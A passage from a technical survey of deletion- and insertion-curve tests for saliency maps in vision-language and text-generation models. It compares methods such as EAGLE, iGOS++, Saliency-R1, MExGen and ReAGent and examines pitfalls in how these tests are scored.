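| IIA | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.457 | 0.576 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.651 | 0.341 | 0.406 | 0.443 |
| T-MM | 0.778 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.528 | 0.575 | 0.594 |

The search scores best in every column. The ranking of the other methods depends on the model. IIA is a close second on LLaVA-1.5 but last on LLaVA-OneVision. A curve that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 has an area of 0.5, so T-MM's 0.869 means that deleting the pixels it ranks highest barely affected the answer's probability until most of the picture was gone. The table doesn't include a random deletion order, which might score above or below 0.5.

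On CV-Bench, the search reached an insertion score of 0.965 with LLaVA-1.5. If the insertion curve never rose above 1, the answer's probability must have recovered almost completely as soon as the first few pixels returned. More likely, some partial pictures supported the answer better than the whole picture did, which pushed the curve above 1.

Curves can also go below 0, since the ends of the scale are only reference points. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rescales in a similar way, with the blank picture at 0 and the original at 100, and reports insertion scores as low as −13.5. In those cases, restoring a few pixels to the blank picture made the original answer less likely.

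Rescaling requires answers that depend on the picture, so Xing and colleagues dropped more than half of the questions. The degree of dependence varies by model. With the picture fully blurred, LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability on a quarter of the MMVP questions. For Cambrian, which combines several image encoders, the same was true of 3% of the questions.

Some of this difference may come from the length of the answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each of ten tokens loses 12% of its probability, the answer loses 72%. A model that writes longer answers will seem to depend more on the picture, and Cambrian's answers often include details that the question didn't ask for.

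The evidence that selecting crucial tokens improves the maps is weak. Scoring the whole sentence instead gave a clearly worse deletion score only on MMVP. Even there, choosing tokens with an ordinary keyword extractor, which doesn't use the image, scored 0.367, against 0.366 for the crucial tokens. On CV-Bench the two scored the same. Xing and colleagues also don't say whether they evaluated all these maps on the same tokens. If they evaluated each version on its own tokens, the scores reflect differences in the tests as well as in the maps.

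### All tokens or only the sensitive ones

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, computed deletion scores for the same maps in two ways, over all the original tokens and over only the *sensitive* ones, whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked. In both cases they plot the mean token probability without rescaling it. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into 64 regions that follow visible outlines and searches for the best ranking of them.

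For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, the deletion scores were as follows. LLaVA-CAM is a gradient-based method, and iGOS++ is the search by Xing and colleagues.

| Method | All tokens | Sensitive tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.7745 | 0.6044 |
| iGOS++ | 0.7698 | 0.5781 |
| EAGLE | 0.7474 | 0.5027 |

Sensitive tokens by definition lose probability without the picture, so their curves have to end lower. EAGLE's much lower score over these tokens therefore doesn't mean that its maps explain them better. Comparing methods is more useful. The best and worst scores differ by 0.102 over the sensitive tokens but by only 0.027 over all tokens, because the other tokens hardly respond to any deletion and dilute the differences between maps.

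We can also put an upper limit on how far the curves fell. Chen and colleagues report the average highest score that each method reached as it restored the picture. Restoration ends with the intact picture, so the average intact score can't be higher than the lowest of these averages, which is 0.7965 over all tokens and 0.7236 over the sensitive ones. EAGLE's deletions therefore lowered the mean probability by an average of at most 0.05 over all tokens and 0.22 over the sensitive ones. For captions of everyday photographs, the same calculation gives 0.15 and 0.29. Captions seem to depend more on the picture than these answers do, and Chen and colleagues likewise attribute their smaller gains on questions to reasoning and language habits.

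The two definitions can select different tokens. Suppose blurring the picture lowers one token's probability from 0.05 to 0.005 and another's from 0.95 to 0.70. The log-likelihood ratios are 2.3 and 0.31, so a log threshold of 1 keeps only the first token. The changes in probability are 0.045 and 0.25, so Chen and colleagues' rule keeps only the second.

Both rules can also miss a token that depends on the picture. Chen and colleagues point out that a token's probability may rise and then fall as parts of the picture are restored. It might be 0.5 with no picture, 0.9 when only the relevant object is visible, and 0.5 again with a distracting object beside it. Comparing only the first and last values would show no effect. They therefore measure how much a token relies on the picture over the whole sequence of restored regions, although they still use the simpler rule to choose tokens for the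 deletion test.

Scores are hard to compare across papers that use different scales. The search by Xing and colleagues scored 0.366 for LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP in their own paper, but 0.7698 or 0.5781 in Chen and colleagues' table. Xing and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of the questions, rescaled the curves and used log-probabilities, so their score can be half as large even if the maps are no better. *DEX-AR* (2026), another method for vision-language models, treats a higher deletion area as better.

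### Stopping after a small deletion

Gong and colleagues delete the top 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels and report the mean log-probability of the original answer, rescaled so that the intact image scores 100 and the blank one 0. They don't compute the area under the deletion curve.

They needed a fast method because they use the maps during training. In a transformer, attention repeatedly adds information from earlier positions to the vector that determines the next token. Their method calculates how much each image patch adds directly to the score of each generated token, ignores negative contributions, and sums the maps over the tokens in the answer. It needs no extra runs of the model and doesn't search for a low deletion score.

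The next table compares it with four other methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 1,000 images from each of two collections. AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers, attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, and TAM measures how strongly each patch's internal vector favours the generated token.

| Method | COCO: 5% | 15% | 30% | GranDf: 5% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1 | 70.96 | 59.45 | 50.34 | 68.91 | 56.95 | 49.22 |
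| AttnLRP | 76.42 | 64.22 | 52.92 | 70.97 | 57.06 | 44.57 |
| Attention rollout | 84.75 | 71.57 | 58.48 | 83.56 | 70.17 | 58.88 |
| TAM | 83.91 | 79.33 | 73.29 | 78.40 | 73.45 | 66.89 |
| Raw attention | 84.44 | 78.90 | 73.50 | 79.72 | 73.02 | 66.58 |

Lower scores are better. On GranDf, Saliency-R1 leads AttnLRP by 2 points after 5% deletion, is level with it at 15%, and trails by almost 5 points at 30%. A single area under the curve would not show this change. The three separate scores show that Saliency-R1 is better at finding the few most important pixels, while AttnLRP is better at ranking the next ones.

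Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, also report results for small deletions (10%, 20% and 30%). They argue that larger deletions mostly measure the effects of an unnatural picture or a score that can't fall much further. They avoid the problem of choosing tokens by testing only words for objects, such as "umbrella", and holding the preceding words fixed.

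Their own maps average readings from copies of the picture at three sizes, then subtract any pattern shared with the maps of earlier words. For Qwen2-VL-2B, deleting the top 10% of pixels lowered the log-probability of an object word by an average of 1.205 with their maps and 0.942 with TAM's. The word typically kept about 30% of its original probability with their maps and 39% with TAM's. At 30% deletion, these figures were 9% and 11%, so the gap between the percentages had narrowed, though the gap in log-probability was almost unchanged.

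### Deleting the question as well

A vision-language model usually gets a question along with the picture, so a saliency map can rank the words of the question as well as parts of the picture. Yuan and colleagues let the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and answer, then hold this text fixed. In their image-only test, they blur patches of the picture. In their joint test, they also replace words of the question with a padding token.

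On MMStar, the VTRACE method scored 0.352 in the image-only test and 0.180 in the joint one (lower is better). These scores have different zero points. The image-only curve reaches 0 when the picture is completely blurred but the question remains, while the joint curve reaches 0 when both are gone. In the joint test, a map can also rank a few influential words first. A lower joint score therefore doesn't mean the map is more faithful to the picture, and a method could do well in the joint test even if it ranks the patches poorly.

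Indirect contributions, which pass through intermediate tokens, seem to matter for long reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues removed them from VTRACE, its image-only deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.362, and its joint score from 0.187 to 0.273. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, count only direct contributions, citing earlier work that found indirect ones to be minor. Indirect contributions may matter less for the short captions on which Gong and colleagues tested their maps.

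Yuan and colleagues add a measure that accounts for the size of the saliency scores. At each step, they compare the share of saliency still in the input with the rescaled probability of the answer, and add the gap to the curve. If the rescaled probability is 0.3 and 60% of the saliency remains, the point moves from 0.3 to 0.6. The measure can therefore penalize a map for exaggerating or understating differences between regions, which the ordinary deletion score does not do.

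### Searching for a low score

The best deletion scores in the tables for LLaVA-1.5 belong to methods that search for nearly the same thing that the test rewards. Let $M$ be a mask that is 1 where the picture stays intact and 0 where it is blurred. Xing and colleagues look for the mask that minimises

$$f\big(I\odot M+\tilde I\odot(1-M)\big)-f\big(I\odot(1-M)+\tilde I\odot M\big)+g(M).$$

The first term is the answer's score after blurring the region the mask marks. The second is the score when only that region is visible. $g(M)$ keeps the region small and smooth. This objective adds an insertion term to Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game. The search uses the same blurred picture as the test.

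The match is closer still for EAGLE. Let $V$ be the set of all $N$ regions, $S_r$ the first $r$ regions in the ranking, and $n$ the number of tokens. EAGLE tries to maximise the sum over $r$ of

$$F(S_r)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid S_r)+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[1-p(y_t\mid V\setminus S_r)\big],$$

where each probability also depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The first sum is $n$ times the height of the insertion curve, and the second is $n$ minus $n$ times the height of the deletion curve. If the regions are about the same size, then

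$$\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{r=1}^{N}F(S_r)\approx 1+\text{insertion score}-\text{deletion score}.$$

EAGLE therefore searches for the best possible insertion and deletion scores, much as Zhou and Shah did on film reviews. It adds one region at a time, so it may miss the best ranking, but it tries up to 2,080 combinations for 64 regions. The search took about four minutes per answer for LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, compared with 35 seconds for iGOS++.

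Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to measure the advantage this gives. They removed each half of $F$ in turn and scored the resulting maps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on captions:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, both halves | 0.7006 | 0.4597 |
| EAGLE, insertion half only | 0.6981 | 0.5253 |
| EAGLE, deletion half only | 0.6176 | 0.4613 |
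| iGOS++ | 0.5603 | 0.5072 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.5605 | 0.5464 |

When the search uses only the insertion half, it doesn't optimise the deletion score directly. Its deletion score is then worse than that of iGOS++, which does optimise it directly, and only 0.021 better than LLaVA-CAM's. The full method leads LLaVA-CAM by 0.087, so about three-quarters of that lead depends on optimising the deletion score directly. On the insertion test, the search with only the deletion half keeps about 40% of the full method's lead. Some of the advantage therefore carries over from one test to the other, which would be unlikely if the search found only quirks of a single test.

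*Learn to Rank* (2026) openly optimises the metric by training a network to produce maps, with smooth approximations of the deletion and insertion scores as the training objective. It presents this as a way to avoid assumptions about how the model behaves. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a search that by default rewards only regions sufficient for the answer, so its deletion scores are somewhat more independent evidence than EAGLE's.

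A search can be useful even if its own score is weak evidence of its quality. Chen and colleagues suggest that their results indicate how well any method could do. For the same model and answers, EAGLE's score could serve as a reference point for methods that need less computation, as the best achievable score does in the rescaling by Edin and colleagues.

### Pointing at objects and correcting answers

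Tests that the search doesn't optimise can provide further evidence. Chen and colleagues used the pointing game on captions, checking whether the most salient point for a word such as "boat" fell inside a box around the object. For LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE succeeded 80.5% of the time, iGOS++ 66.2% and LLaVA-CAM 24.7%. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/77, so the test probably involved only 77 words. EAGLE would then have succeeded on 62 of them and iGOS++ on 51.

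The pointing game result can't show that the maps are faithful, because the game measures plausibility and a model could recognise a boat by the water around it. But the result makes it less likely that the search merely found odd patterns of deletion that confuse the model, since such patterns would be unlikely to fall on the right object so often.

Xing and colleagues compared their maps with records of where people looked when answering questions about pictures, and found almost no overlap. The rank correlation was about −0.2 for both LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. They conclude that the models use pictures differently from people. That may be true, but a search that picks out unusual pixels could produce the same result.

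Chen and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers. They chose cases in which the model wrongly answered a yes-or-no question about whether an object was in a picture, then removed regions until it answered correctly. In one case, InternVL3.5 failed to detect a spoon partly hidden by a fork, and removing the head of the fork corrected the answer. In another, LLaVA-1.5 had apparently mistaken a surfboard for a snowboard.

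They measured the average share of the picture they had to remove and how often removing at most 10% of the regions was enough. Across three models, EAGLE improved on the strongest competitor by 73% to 83% on the first measure and roughly doubled the competitor's success rate on the second. Here the model writes a new answer after each removal, so the test checks the text it generates without a fixed prefix.

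This test isn't independent of the search either. EAGLE computes the map for the *correct* answer, so its search already favors regions whose presence or absence makes that answer more likely. With only two possible answers, a small change may also be enough to flip an uncertain answer. Useful controls would measure how often removing the same number of random regions corrects an answer, and how often a similar search can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

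The same kind of circularity can arise when researchers train the model instead of the map. Gong and colleagues reward their model for putting more of its saliency inside boxes that people drew around the relevant part of a picture. The share inside the box was 19.3% for the original model and 30.1% after training. But the reward measures this same share, so the increase shows mainly that the training worked.

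Their noise test is more informative because it doesn't use saliency maps. They added random noise to either the relevant part of each picture or the background, and measured how many questions the model still answered correctly. With noise in the relevant part, the trained model lost 16.4 points of accuracy at the lower noise level and 25.5 at the higher one, while the original model lost 10.0 and 20.3. With noise in the background, the trained model lost 8.0 and 15.4 points and the original lost 6.9 and 15.4, so the figures don't support Gong and colleagues' claim that the trained model lost less. Training apparently made the model rely more on the parts of the picture that people considered relevant, but there is no sign that it relies less on the background.

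## Language models: deleting words from a text input

Words are easier to delete than pixels because a researcher can remove a word and join the text on either side without choosing a fill value. But the remaining sentence may be ungrammatical or have a different meaning. A language model's input also includes the words it has already generated, so the researcher has to decide whether those can be deleted too.

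### Fifty maps of one summary

Tuckey, Broda and Russo ran an early test of this kind in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (2019). They trained a small summariser on news articles. It took the first 400 words of an article as input and generated a summary of up to 200 words. The summaries often became repetitive after the first 50 words, so the researchers used LRP to make a saliency map for each of those 50 words only.

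The 50 maps for an article were almost identical. In a story about a plane crash, the maps for "the" and "investigation", 23 words apart in the summary, highlighted mostly the same words. Neither highlighted "video", although the summary was largely about a video. The attention weights, by contrast, changed a lot from word to word.

To rank the words, Tuckey and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the 50 maps, so negative scores counted as much as positive ones. They deleted the top-ranked words from the article and read the new summary, then did the same with the lowest-ranked words. For the crash story, deleting the top 7% (about 28 words) made the model repeat its placeholder for unknown words, while deleting the bottom 7% still gave a summary about the video. For another article, neither deletion clearly did more damage than the other. They concluded that only the first map was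 trustworthy, and that nobody could have known this from the maps alone.

The paper discusses only two articles in detail and doesn't score the summaries, so we can't tell how often the maps fail. It also looks for deletions that make the summary worse, although a faithful map only has to identify words whose deletion changes it. For the second article, deleting the top words gave a text about the Taliban and a Chinese campaign, and deleting the bottom words gave one about a school attack in Peshawar. Comparing each text with the model's original summary would show which deletion changed the content more. The paper uses absolute values because these seemed to give the best results, so the maps were selected partly with the same test used to evaluate them.

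### Showing or removing parts of an article

In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) evaluated attributions with a numerical measure instead of by reading them. They kept the summary fixed up to some point and tracked the probability of the next token that the model had originally written. The model was BART, a widely used encoder-decoder summariser.

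Before testing any maps, they checked which tokens depended on the article at all. They ran the summariser without an article, ran a general language model without one, and compared both sets of predictions with those of the full system. Their measure of difference was

$$\sum_v\left|P(v)-P'(v)\right|,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It ranges from 0 to 2, and they counted anything up to 0.5 as a match. They had found the KL divergence, which SPES uses, very unstable with such a large vocabulary.

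On XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries, both models matched the full system on 17.6% of tokens without seeing the article. After "Sadiq", BART wrote "Khan" with or without the article. On another 2.1%, only the summariser matched, typically because it had memorised stock phrases from its training summaries. Deleting words from the article can hardly affect such tokens, so Xu and Durrett tested saliency maps only on the 69.6% that neither model matched without the article. Xing and colleagues later used a similar filter for answers about pictures.

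They then ran four tests, in which they showed the model only the top-ranked tokens, masked those tokens, showed only the top-ranked sentences, or removed those sentences. The score was the loss, the negative log-probability of the original token. It averaged 0.92 with the full article and 4.61 without it, which correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 1%. The table gives the loss after masking or removal, where higher is better:

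| Ranking | 1 token masked | 16 tokens masked | 1 sentence removed | 4 sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.06 | 2.89 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| Order in the article | 0.94 | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.83 |
| Occlusion | 1.30 | 2.98 | 1.86 | 2.44 |
| Attention | 1.44 | 3.33 | 1.59 | 2.45 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.47 | 3.27 | 1.68 | 2.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.56 | 3.46 | 1.74 | 2.60 |

Xu and Durrett conclude that Integrated Gradients is the best method overall, but masking 16 random tokens raised the loss 78% as much as masking the 16 that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Removing four random sentences raised it much less, although four sentences normally contain far more than 16 tokens. Masking the first 16 tokens of the article had very little effect. Scattered masks therefore seem to disrupt the summariser almost wherever they fall, perhaps because they damage many sentences at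 once.

When one token was masked, the random choice achieved only 22% of the increase. The early part of the curve therefore separates a good ranking from chance much better, which is a reason to stop early.

Occlusion scores each token by the effect of masking it. It performs best when one sentence is removed, but comes last among the four real methods when one token is masked, even though the scores and the test should then measure the same thing. The likely reason is that the test also masks neighbouring pieces of text, which the occlusion scores don't take into account.

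### Tokens, words or sentences

Xu and Durrett masked the neighbouring tokens because tokens are often fragments of words. BART's vocabulary, for example, splits "Burberry" into "Bur" and "berry". If only "Bur" is masked, the model can probably recover the word from "berry", which makes a correct saliency map look wrong. Deleting whole words avoids this problem.

They also masked tokens instead of deleting them, since deletion usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. BART was trained on text with masks, but most chatbots were not, so masking gives them input unlike their training data, just as greying out part of an image does for an image classifier.

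Deletion can also leave a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. Removing "not" from "the drug did not work" leaves "the drug did work", and a summariser would then report a success with high confidence. "Not" clearly matters here, so a map is right to rank it first. But the probability of the original summary falls because the input now says the drug worked, whereas masking "not" would leave the result unclear. Deletion and masking can therefore give different scores for the same map.

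Repetition causes a different problem, because if a news article names its main subject ten times, deleting one mention barely changes the model's output. Zhao and Aletras give the example of a medical abstract about the drug aliskiren, where the drug's name appeared more than once in the top fifth of one map. A map that ranks all the mentions highly may do better than one that ranks only one highly.

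Deleting whole sentences keeps the grammar intact but is coarse, and sometimes no single sentence is enough to account for a prediction. Summarizing one XSum article, BART wrote that the dressage champion Charlotte Dujardin would retire after the Rio Olympics, although her horse was the one retiring. No single sentence that Xu and Durrett list gave the token they examined a probability above 0.01, but two of them together gave it 0.63. They found cases where a pair of sentences raised the probability by at least 0.5 over any single one at a rate of 16.7% on the CNN/Daily Mail articles and 6.0% on XSum.

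*JoPA* (2025) addresses this problem for prompts. It searches for a combination of parts that together influence the whole output, rather than scoring each part separately. A deletion curve can show these joint effects because earlier deletions stay in place, but the drop appears only at the deletion that breaks the combination.

*CafGa* (Boyle et al., 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words freely and see the deletion and insertion curves for the resulting explanations. Participants in the study found these explanations more useful than automatic ones.

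Scores for different units aren't directly comparable, however. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.9 with the full text and 0.1 with none of it. If the probability falls all the way at the first step, the area is 0.18 for a text divided into five sentences and 0.104 for one divided into 100 words, so a perfect sentence map would look worse than a perfect word map. Plotting the probability against the share of tokens removed, whatever the units, makes the comparison somewhat fairer.

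### The deletion score in Interpreto

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is a library that includes the deletion metric as a ready-made function. It makes and tests saliency maps for text classifiers and for causal language models, the type behind most chatbots. It doesn't make them for models with a separate encoder, such as BART.

The metric masks the most important units step by step and records a softmax score (a probability between 0 and 1) at each step. It then averages the area under the score curve over all input-target pairs. A lower average indicates more faithful saliency.

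For generated text, Poché and colleagues treat each output token as a separate prediction with its own saliency map. If the metric also treats each token as a separate target, the maps don't need to be combined as Tuckey and colleagues did. But averaging over all targets would then give a 100-token answer ten times the weight of a 10-token answer.

By default, the curve has 100 steps, so a 2,000-word prompt would lose 20 words at a time and the order within each group would have no effect. A user can also stop early, for example after half of the units. Interpreto's documentation recommends this for long inputs, where many units have low scores. Stopping early may have another advantage, because in Xu and Durrett's results a random order does relatively more damage later in the curve.

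Stopping the deletion early changes the score. If the probability falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1, its average is 0.5 over the whole curve but 0.7 over the first half. Anyone reporting a score therefore needs to report the stopping point too.

The library also makes maps for logits by default, but the metric plots probabilities, so a map may score worse because of the mismatch that *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* measured. The log of a tutorial example suggests that the library also adds a new token with a random vector to the model's vocabulary by default, presumably to stand for masked words. If so, the model was not trained on the token that replaces those words.

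In *Interpreto attribution tutorial*, Jourdan and Poché estimate that the average scores need about 1,000 samples to settle. Their example prints "higher is better" beside a deletion score of 0.08. This contradicts the metric's documentation, and a user who followed the label would choose the worst map.

It isn't clear from the documentation whether the metric feeds earlier output tokens back to the model or can mask them along with the prompt. Feeding them back seems likely, because users normally supply the finished output as the target, and a causal model can't sensibly predict the fifth word of an answer without the first four. Masking them would change what the score means, especially for long answers.

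### Scoring a new text by its similarity to the old one

Many companies give users a model's text but not its probabilities. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues present MExGen, a method designed to work with or without probabilities. They call any function that turns an output into a number a *scalarizer*. For a changed input $x$, the scalarizer $S(x)$ is the average log-probability of the original output's tokens given $x$. If only text is available, $S(x)$ is instead the similarity of the new output to the original, measured with BERTScore, for example.

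MExGen first scores whole sentences, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. This saves a lot of computation for long inputs. Xu and Durrett had tried a similar shortcut, which cut the running time of occlusion by 97% without making its top tokens any less informative. (It does miss cases in which the model combines several sentences.)

The main version of MExGen, C-LIME, perturbs a few units at a time and fits a linear model to the results. Let $z^{(i)}$ be a list with a 1 for each unit that is intact in the $i$-th changed input $x^{(i)}$ and a 0 for each unit that isn't. The saliency scores are the weights

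$$\xi=\arg\min_w\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z^{(i)})\left(w^\top z^{(i)}-S(x^{(i)})\right)^2+\lambda R(w),$$

where $\pi$ sets how much each changed input counts and $\lambda R(w)$ discourages overfitting. The number of changed inputs $n$ is only about ten times the number of units, while ordinary LIME uses thousands.

To test the maps, Monteiro Paes and colleagues perturb the top-ranked units and plot the *drop* in a scalarizer, so a large area is good. They stop after 20% of the tokens. These are the areas from the 2024 version of the paper:

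| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBART | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The last three columns show versions of MExGen. L-SHAP reduces the computation SHAP needs by using only neighbouring units, and leave-one-out perturbs each unit once. PartitionSHAP, the standard text method in the SHAP library, gives one score to each cluster of neighbouring tokens. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages, and the other rows are for summaries.

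C-LIME scores better than PartitionSHAP in every row, but by a large margin only for DistilBART. Leave-one-out also achieves most of that improvement, which suggests that, for DistilBART, dividing the text into sentences and phrases matters more than the algorithm. For Flan-UL2, leave-one-out scores worse than PartitionSHAP, so the algorithm does matter for that model. The table does not include a random deletion order for comparison.

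In each row of the table, the researchers used the same scalarizer to make the maps and to test them, so every method had the advantage of explaining the quantity that the curve plots. For DistilBART, they also tested maps made with one scalarizer on curves that used another. Maps made from log-probabilities did well whether the curve plotted log-probability or one of two similarity measures. Maps made from BERTScore, which needs only text, could beat PartitionSHAP even on a log-probability curve. The results with different scalarizers are better evidence of faithfulness than the table, because the maps explain a different quantity from the one tested.

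However, in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more participants thought the BERTScore maps explained the model faithfully than thought the log-probability maps did. The participants saw an article, a summary and coloured text, but not the effect of deleting words, so their answers measure plausibility. The researchers also describe the survey as a study of perception.

The 2025 version of the paper adds a comparison between MExGen and language models' explanations of their own outputs. The researchers asked models to rank the parts of a text that had influenced their output. A deletion curve can test these self-explanations because it requires only a ranking. The researchers report that MExGen's rankings were more faithful, even when the self-explanations came from a model as strong as DeepSeek-V3.

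### Replacing words with plausible ones

MExGen's 2025 version simply drops words. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace them instead, which keeps the text readable. Their method explains one generated token at a time:

1. Give every preceding token a random importance score.
2. Choose 30% of these tokens at random and replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa, another language model.
3. Measure the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the token to explain.
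4. Add $\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the scores of the replaced tokens and subtract it from the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the token to explain is among the model's three best guesses even after the least important 70% of the text has been replaced.

For example, if a replacement lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, $\Delta p$ is 0.6 and the replaced tokens' scores rise by about 1.39. A final step rescales the scores to sum to 1.

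A plausible replacement can change the meaning, as deleting "not" does. One of their prompts describes a flight to Japan and ends with "I was staying in the capital", so the expected next word is "Tokyo". If RoBERTa replaces "Japan" with "France", "Tokyo" becomes unlikely because the capital is now Paris. If RoBERTa picks "Japan" again, the text stays the same and the word looks unimportant. Repeating the process with many random replacements should reduce the effect of chance.

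Zhao and Shan evaluated the maps with Zhao and Aletras's soft masking, which erases part of each word's vector in proportion to its score. The original formulas track the probability of a predicted class. Treating each output token as a class worked badly because the probability of a particular token was too sensitive with such a large vocabulary, so Zhao and Shan adapted the formulas.

The ReAGent paper reports that the method was consistently more faithful than seven common methods on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The prompts averaged only 35 to 50 tokens, so the result may not hold for long documents. The stopping rule in step 5 also resembles the sufficiency half of the evaluation, since both check whether the model can still predict the token from the most important words. The importance scores sum to 1, so they average less than 0.03 in a 36-token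 prompt. Unless the evaluation rescales them, soft masking would erase less than 3% of the numbers that represent the text, which is too little for a meaningful deletion test.

### Training new translators with the maps

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, evaluated saliency maps without deleting words. They made maps for an existing translation model, trained new models that received these maps as extra information, and measured the gain in BLEU. If a map contains information about how source and target words relate, the new model should translate better.

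| Extra information | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Gradient maps | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| Attention maps | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Value zeroing maps | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Matching parts of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |

Value zeroing measures how much a token's internal representation changes when another token's contribution is set to zero. Value zeroing and attention helped a lot, while gradients barely helped.

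The last row shows why these gains don't measure faithfulness. The gains in that row come from a table of which source and target words are the same part of speech, such as two nouns. That table doesn't explain any model, yet it helped more than any saliency map for two of the four language pairs.

The new models also receive the maps during testing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compute each map from a source sentence and its translation, so a map may reveal something about the translation that the model is supposed to produce. Rong and colleagues found a similar leak in retraining tests, where the shape of a mask can reveal the class. A deletion test on the original translation model would avoid both problems.

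### The model's own earlier text

ReAGent scores every token before the one it explains, including words the model has just written. Xu and Durrett recommend scoring only the source text, because recent output words always seem relevant and make the rest of the saliency map harder to read. This choice matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

Suppose a prompt asks how many apples someone has after starting with 3 and buying 4. The model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then the answer, "7". In this invented example, the probability of the final "7" depends on what we mask:

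| | Reasoning intact | Result masked in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt intact | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| "3" masked in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Masking "3" in the prompt lowers the probability by only 0.01, because the model can copy the result from its reasoning. A map that correctly ranks "3" first would therefore get a poor deletion score. Masking only the result in the reasoning also has little effect, since the model can add the numbers again. The probability drops sharply only when both are masked, as with the film review in which either "superb" or "excellent" was enough.

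Allowing deletions from both the prompt and the reasoning would register this collapse, but the longer text could dominate the score. If the prompt has 50 words and the reasoning has 450, deleting words in the order a map ranks them could remove a tenth of the whole text without removing any of the prompt. This could easily happen, since generated tokens received most of the saliency in the retrieval test by Pan and colleagues. The score would then mostly measure how well a map finds the line of reasoning that states the result. Separate curves for the prompt and the reasoning would at least show which of the two a map ranks well.

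Neither curve would show how the prompt shaped the reasoning. To show that, the model has to write new reasoning after each deletion from the prompt, much as in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues. Without the "3", the model could write "3 + 4 = 7" only by guessing, and the probability of the original answer would fall, as it should. This is much slower, because a 100-step curve would require the model to write its reasoning 100 times for every question.
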